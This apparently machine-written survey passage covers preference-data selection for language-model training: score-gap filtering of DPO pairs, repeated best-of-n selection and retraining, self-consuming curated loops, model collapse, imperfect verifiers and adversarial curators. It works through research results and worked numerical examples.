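The smaller the score gap between the two answers in a pair, the harder it is to tell which is better. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained with ordinary DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Larger gaps gave better results, although the paper also cites evidence that removing hard pairs can do harm. By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) kept only a tenth of the pairs in each dataset, favoring those with small gaps.

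In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a 2026 conference paper, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues compared easy and hard pairs in reward-model training, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores are correct by definition. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially for smaller models, and the advantage persisted when they added noise to the scores. Training on the easiest 20 per cent of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute.

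The oracle matters because scoring errors alone could make hard pairs look bad. If quality and scoring error have equal variances, the chosen answer is actually worse in 43 per cent of pairs whose scores differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, but in only 8 per cent of pairs whose scores differ by two standard deviations. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found evidence of this effect, since difficult examples did more damage in a dataset with known labelling mistakes than in a cleaner one. But Wibisono and colleagues found an advantage for easy pairs even with correct scores, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation.

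Different definitions of difficulty explain some of the remaining disagreement. The study that favored small gaps measured an implicit gap, calculated from a DPO-trained model's own probabilities instead of a reward model's scores. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, report that the two measures often contradict each other on the same data. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* measured the difficulty of prompts, by how often the starting model succeeded, and found that GRPO training on the hardest prompts produced the largest gains, up to 47 per cent. A hard prompt can still produce an easy pair. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, pairing its correct answer with a wrong one gives a large gap in correctness.

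### Discarding small gaps also discards prompts

When each prompt has only one pair, a rule that drops pairs with small score gaps also removes prompts, even though it looks like a quality check on answers. The removed prompts are mostly those where the model's answers have similar scores.

Suppose the scores of answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3 for half of the prompts and 0.1 for the other half. The developer samples five answers to each prompt and keeps the best-worst pair if the gap is at least 0.35. This keeps about 92 per cent of the pairs from the first group but only 10 per cent from the second, so the first group's share of the data rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Keeping only the 20 per cent of pairs with the largest gaps instead would remove almost all of the second group.

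Scores vary little when the model has mastered a prompt, when it fails every time, or when the reward model can't tell its answers apart. With pass-or-fail scores, a prompt whose answers all pass or all fail has no gap between its best and worst scores. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) therefore built its DPO pairs without the questions that the model failed in all eight attempts. This removes most of the hardest questions, as does the rule that keeps only mathematics problems with mixed outcomes.

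A large gap can also mean that the scores are noisy. Suppose answer quality has a standard deviation of 1 on two prompts, but the scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first and 2 on the second. With five samples per prompt, the expected score gaps are 2.6 and 5.2, while the expected differences in true quality are 2.1 and 1.0. Filtering for large gaps would therefore favor the second prompt, where the quality difference is smaller. Within a single prompt, a larger gap is better evidence that the chosen answer is better, but this isn't true across prompts unless the scores are equally reliable. *Less is More* (2025), which also selects pairs with large gaps, combines gaps from several sources to reduce this noise.

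Filtering pairs by other criteria can also change the mix of tasks. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) built pairs from runs that diverge at some action. It removed a pair if the chosen run had gone wrong before that point or if the rejected action was correct. This removed 57 per cent of retail pairs, 26 per cent of airline pairs, 14 per cent of telecom pairs and 12 per cent of banking pairs. If each field had supplied a quarter of the pairs before filtering, retail's share would have fallen to 15 per cent and banking's would have risen to 30 per cent.

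To limit these changes, a developer can set a separate threshold for each kind of prompt, or keep a fixed share of pairs from each. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of its prompt's scores would remove the bias toward prompts with widely spread scores, but it would also keep prompts whose answers hardly differ in quality. For those prompts, the developer could fine-tune on the best answer alone, which keeps them in the training data without training the model on a distinction that may be mostly noise.

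## Selecting and retraining over many rounds

Developers often repeat the whole procedure. Meta did so for successive versions of Llama 2, and Kim and colleagues sampled their second set of preference pairs from a model that the first set had improved. Each round selects from answers that earlier rounds have shaped, so both the gains and the biases compound.

### How selection compounds

Suppose that fine-tuning reproduces the best-of-n distribution exactly. If a share F(s) of the original model's answers score at most s, then a share F(s)^n of the new model's answers do. Each further round of selection and retraining raises this share to the power n again, so after t rounds it is F(s)^(n^t). This is the distribution of the best of n^t answers from the original model. Sessa and colleagues use this identity to train in small steps. Ten rounds of best-of-2 have the same target distribution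 as one round of best-of-1,024, but don't require generating 1,024 answers to a prompt.

The table covers five rounds with n = 4, or twenty answers per prompt in total. The last two columns are calculated assuming that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The winning score is calculated for an exact scorer. The final column uses the earlier reward model that gives huge false scores to 1 per cent of answers, all of ordinary quality.

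| Round | Equivalent to the best of | KL divergence from original, in nats | Sum of the rounds' own KL divergences | Expected winning score, exact scorer | Expected true quality, faulty scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.27 | 1.77 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 2.55 | 2.83 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.18 | 3.25 | 0.00 |

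Adding up the rounds' KL divergences understates the total distance because each is an average over that round's winners. The answers that survive all five rounds ranked near the top in the early rounds, each of which made them almost four times as common. Averaged over the final answers, the first round contributes 1.38 nats instead of 0.64. The total of 5.93 nats is an upper limit for a real model, which can repeat answers or produce tied scores.

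With the faulty scorer, true quality peaks after the second round and is back at the original average by the fifth, while the scores keep rising. A small n in each round therefore gives little protection if there are many rounds. The calculation assumes that the same reward model is used in every round and always gives the same answer the same score. Meta updated its reward model between rounds, which gave it a chance to correct such errors before they compounded.

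A second round of selection can also remove a kind of output that the first only made less common. In the earlier example, where no rhyming poem scored in the reward model's top tenth, one round of best-of-16 cut the share of rhyming poems from 30 per cent to 6. A second round would cut it to less than one in a trillion.

In practice, a trained model usually falls short of best-of-n, and the shortfall compounds over successive rounds. The BoNBoN dialogue model trained with n = 8 did about as well as best-of-6. If every round fell short by the same amount, five rounds would match the best of 7,776 answers instead of 32,768. The KL divergence would fall only from 9.4 to 8.0 nats, since it grows with the logarithm of n.

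Incomplete training is another shortfall, and it makes more difference. Suppose that in each round, half of the model's answers come to follow the best-of-4 distribution and half still follow the previous model's. After five rounds, 1.8 per cent of answers fall below the original median, where exact training would leave practically none. Incomplete training thus preserves some variety, along with some bad answers.

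### People choosing among several outputs

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which users select the training data. Midjourney, an image generator, shows four images for each prompt, and the user picks a favorite to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns from what users picked.

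Users in this analysis don't always pick the best output. If K outputs have rewards r(x₁) to r(x_K), the user picks x_k with probability e^(r(x_k)) divided by the sum of e^(r(x_j)) over all K outputs. An output whose reward is higher by 1 is therefore 2.7 times as likely to win as another in the same batch. If the next model matches the picked outputs exactly, each round multiplies the frequency of an output x by

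K·e^(r(x)) / [e^(r(x)) + e^(r(x₁)) + … + e^(r(x_(K−1)))],

averaged over the K−1 other outputs that might appear beside it. The factor never exceeds K. When K is very large it approaches e^(r(x)) divided by the average of e^r, so t rounds multiply an output's frequency by a factor proportional to e^(t·r(x)). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1/t has the same optimum.

Random choice slows the process. For a model with two equally likely outputs whose rewards differ by 1, best-of-4 raises the better output's share to 94 per cent in one round. When users choose among four outputs instead, the share reaches 68 per cent after one round and 98 per cent after five.

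Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of w = e^r rises until it reaches its maximum, w*. Within a batch, the expected w of the picked output exceeds the plain average by the sum of (w_i − w_j)² over all pairs, divided by K times the sum of the w values. This is never negative. Each squared difference averages twice the variance of w, the batch contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, and its w values sum to at most K·w*. The gain in each round is therefore at least

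((K−1)/K)·Var(w)/w*.

Since the average can't exceed w*, the total gain is finite, which forces the variance towards zero. The proof also shows that the share of outputs close to the maximum never falls, so the outputs can't all get stuck at some lower reward.

The paper illustrates the theorem with a generator pretrained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images, a simulated user chose 2,500 of them, and the model retrained on those. The reward came from a classifier with 92.39 per cent accuracy. When the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes.

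A second experiment is closer to what might happen by accident. The reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely, so it was not designed to favor any class. The class proportions still grew increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. The individual images scored better on a standard measure of realism, so someone inspecting them one at a time would have approved of the change.

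### When the loop ends with a single output

When the variance is zero, all the remaining outputs have the same reward, but there can still be many of them. Ferbach and colleagues show that if the original model gives some probability to outputs with the maximum reward, the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, prove the corresponding result for repeated best-of-n, where tied best answers also keep their original proportions.

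If a test suite only passes or fails programs, and 30 per cent of the original programs pass, the passing programs never become more than 3.3 times as common as they were at the start, however many rounds the developer runs. Their frequencies relative to one another stay the same, and the KL divergence from the original distribution never exceeds 1.2 nats. The loop converges on a single output only if one output scores higher than all the others, as happens when a reward model gives every answer a slightly different decimal score.

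The selection rule determines how fast a tiny difference in score takes effect. Suppose two equally likely answers score 0.80 and 0.81. Best-of-n uses only rank, so five rounds with n = 4 virtually eliminate the lower-scoring answer. Under Ferbach and colleagues' rule, the same five rounds raise the higher-scoring answer's share to at most 51 per cent. Rounding scores, or breaking near-ties at random, would bring best-of-n closer to this rule.

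Variety is useful if the developer plans to keep using best-of-n after training, because extra samples don't help a model that always gives the same answer. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes methods that train a model for this use. The model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, and to explore more as n grows.

### Mixing in real data

The simplest protection is to include fixed reference data in every round, either real data or output from the original model. If half of each training set is reference data, no output can fall below half of its reference frequency, whatever the selector prefers. Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of e^r still remains above its reference level. They also bound the drift when the reference share exceeds (K−1)/K. For K = 4, this threshold is 75 per cent, and at a 90 per cent share the KL divergence from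 the reference distribution never exceeds 0.41 nats. The proof assumes only that selection multiplies a frequency by at most K, so it also covers best-of-n.

A calculation for best-of-n shows what happens on either side of this threshold. Let G(u) be the share of the model's answers at or below quantile u of the reference distribution, and let α be the reference share. Each round replaces G with α·u + (1−α)·G^n. The table gives the values G(u) settles at for n = 4, assuming continuous scores and a reference set with the original model's distribution.

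| Reference share of each training set | Average percentile of answers in the long run | Share of answers from the original top 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53rd | 1.5% |
| 75% | 60th | 7% |
| 50% | 74th | 46% |
| 25% | 87th | 75% |

With less than 75 per cent reference data, part of the output concentrates in an ever narrower band at the very top, though the rest stays varied. Above 75 per cent, the distribution remains well spread, but the average answer hardly improves, whereas a single round of best-of-4 without any reference data raises it to the 80th percentile. A developer therefore can't keep the strict guarantee and still get most of the benefit of repeated selection.

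In Ferbach and colleagues' test with real images, two-thirds of each training set was real. The classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The theorem doesn't explain this stability unless K was 2. If each kept image had come from its own batch of twenty, a possible reading of the figures 50,000 and 2,500, the guarantee would have required over 95 per cent real data.

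Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that above the same threshold the loop converges to a single distribution at a geometric rate. They also consider a selector whose rewards are slightly wrong. Without reference data, an arbitrarily small error can change the outcome completely. For example, if output A has a reward of 1.00 and output B has 0.99, adding 0.02 to B makes the loop converge entirely to B instead of A. With K = 4 and 90 per cent reference data, errors of up to 0.1 can change the share of any group of outputs by at most 1.7 percentage points. They leave open whether the loop always converges with less reference data and a finite K.

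### Model collapse and imperfect verifiers

Researchers first worried about training on generated data because of model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023. It can happen even when nobody selects among the outputs. Suppose one output in 10,000 has a rare feature, and the next model trains on 10,000 outputs. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them has the feature, and a model that never sees it may never produce it again. These chance losses accumulate over the rounds, and rare content disappears first.

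Retraining without selection doesn't systematically favor any answers, and with unlimited data and a perfect learner it would change nothing. Best-of-n would still remove low-scoring content under those conditions, and it works much faster than unselected retraining on finite data. Two rounds of best-of-4 make an answer that started at the median score about 2,000 times rarer. Chance losses can also occur alongside selection. Selection preserves the relative proportions of tied answers on average, but with a finite dataset some of them will drop out by chance.

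Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, use the term for any case in which a model trained on synthetic data does worse than the model that generated it. They asked how good a verifier must be to prevent this. In their theory, a generator assigns one of two labels to each example and gets a share p of them wrong. The verifier keeps a correctly labelled example with probability φ and a wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

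p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and perfectly wrong if p is above it.

The condition p < p* means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the kept data, or (1−p)φ > pψ. With no verifier, p* is 0.5. A verifier that keeps 90 per cent of correct labels and 30 per cent of wrong ones raises it to 0.75, so the condition would still hold if the generator were wrong 70 per cent of the time. The theory also assumes that whether one example is kept doesn't depend on the others, but best-of-n sampling keeps an answer only if the other candidates score lower.

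Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small model trained on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Its answers were correct to within 1 per cent for 20.2 per cent of new matrices. A search that kept 50 candidate answers included a correct one for 60.4 per cent of matrices, but the model often failed to rank it first. The candidate it gave the highest probability was correct for only 19.2 per cent of matrices.

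New models trained on the generator's unverified answers did worse than the generator, even with 10 million examples. A perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. When the researchers let some wrong answers through, the new model trained on 10 million examples overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, where the verifier accepted 54 per cent of wrong answers. Only about a third of the kept answers were then right. Feng and colleagues call 0.65 close to the generator's error rate, but the generator was 20.2 per cent accurate, so its error rate was 0.80 and the theory was too strict here. A likely reason is that wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, while with two labels each question has only one possible wrong answer.

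In their language-model experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, used it to summarize all the articles, and trained new models on selections of those summaries. They scored the models' summaries by word overlap with the professional ones. Selecting the best eighth of the generated summaries by this measure produced a model that beat one trained on the whole original dataset. Selecting with a fine-tuned Llama-3 worked about as well as choosing at random, even though Llama-3 was a better summarizer than Llama-2. Selecting the summaries to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability produced a model better than the one that generated them.

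The improvement from self-selection, which seems surprising given the eigenvalue result, came partly from a changed mix of prompts. Feng and colleagues explain that the summarizer chose among articles as well as summaries, and had access to articles that the generator had never trained on. Both experiments involved only one round of selection and retraining, so they show that a verifier can prevent an immediate loss, but they don't show its effect after ten rounds.

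### Curators who disagree or cheat

Real users don't share one reward function. Zhao and colleagues represent their differences as random variation around a common reward, and show that with very large batches the loop maximizes the average of e^r over that variation. This average gives great weight to high ratings. Suppose everyone rates output A at 1, while a fifth of users rate output B at 3 and the rest rate it at 0. B has the lower average rating, 0.6, and four users in five prefer A. But the average of e^r is 4.8 for B and 2.7 for A, so B eventually replaces A.

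That result depends on drawing the variation separately for each output in a batch, as if a different person rated each one. If one person with consistent tastes makes each choice from a large batch, the same numbers lead to a stable mixture of about 81 per cent A and 19 per cent B. When B is rare, the few people who prefer it still pick it whenever they choose, so its share recovers. Disagreement can therefore preserve variety, provided that people choose for themselves. A reward model trained to predict average opinion would remove this protection.

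In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a company that pays people to make misleading choices on a rival's platform. They show that the loop still improves if the attackers' e^r is positively correlated with that of genuine users across the model's outputs. If the correlation is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, although a weak attack may still fail.

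The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, ranking the ten classes by preference, with rewards from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for trucks. In each round, they kept 25,000 of the model's 50,000 generated images for retraining. With unaltered preference labels, airplanes became steadily more common. When the researchers reversed 20 per cent of the labels at random, the model still produced a reasonable share of the favored classes, but the reward fluctuated and results varied greatly between runs. When they instead chose the 20 per cent whose reversal would do the most harm, the model ended up producing mostly the least favored classes. A minority of labels could have this effect because they helped train the reward model, which influenced every selection.

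Wei and Zhang also added real images in several proportions. This moved the class mix back towards that of the real images, but not towards what users preferred. Real data could do no more than this, because its equal mix of the ten classes has an average reward of 5.5 regardless of how much is added. A single round of honest selection had already reached 6.36, and a single round under the various attacks gave between 5.47 and 5.65. Adding real data limits how far a corrupted selector can shift the model, but the developer needs a trustworthy selector to improve on the real data.

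### Improvement or loss of variety

Ferbach and colleagues' theorem can be read optimistically, as showing that the model steadily approaches what its selector prefers, or pessimistically, as showing that it loses variety and amplifies the selector's mistakes. Both readings describe the same process, since the reward reaches its maximum only when every lower-scoring output has disappeared.

The optimistic reading fits best when the highest-scoring outputs really are good and there are many of them. A thorough test suite for programs comes close to this, because thousands of different programs can pass it. A reward model that scores essays comes less close, because it rarely gives two essays the same score and its largest mistakes tend to be among its highest scores, which belong to the outputs that repeated selection ends up choosing. The theorems behind the pessimistic case assume a fixed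 reward. Correcting the reward model between rounds weakens that case considerably, because an error then has only a round or two to compound.

Evidence from language models in 2025 and 2026 suggests that repeated selection and retraining improves them, but it covers very few rounds. Kim and colleagues found a small further gain in the second round, but they measured win rates, which don't show whether variety fell. Vo and colleagues ran ten-generation chains with a filter that checked only format. The preference for owls weakened over the generations, which suggests that a trait tends to fade if selection doesn't reward it.

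The clearest demonstrations of collapse under selection come from image generators with ten classes, where missing classes are easy to count. Essays and programs have no such list. To look for the same effect in a language model, a developer could keep one reward model fixed for five or more rounds of selection and retraining. After each round, the developer could have people rate a random sample of answers and count how many distinct approaches the model takes to the same prompts. A control run that selects answers at random for the same number of rounds would show how much of any loss comes from retraining alone.
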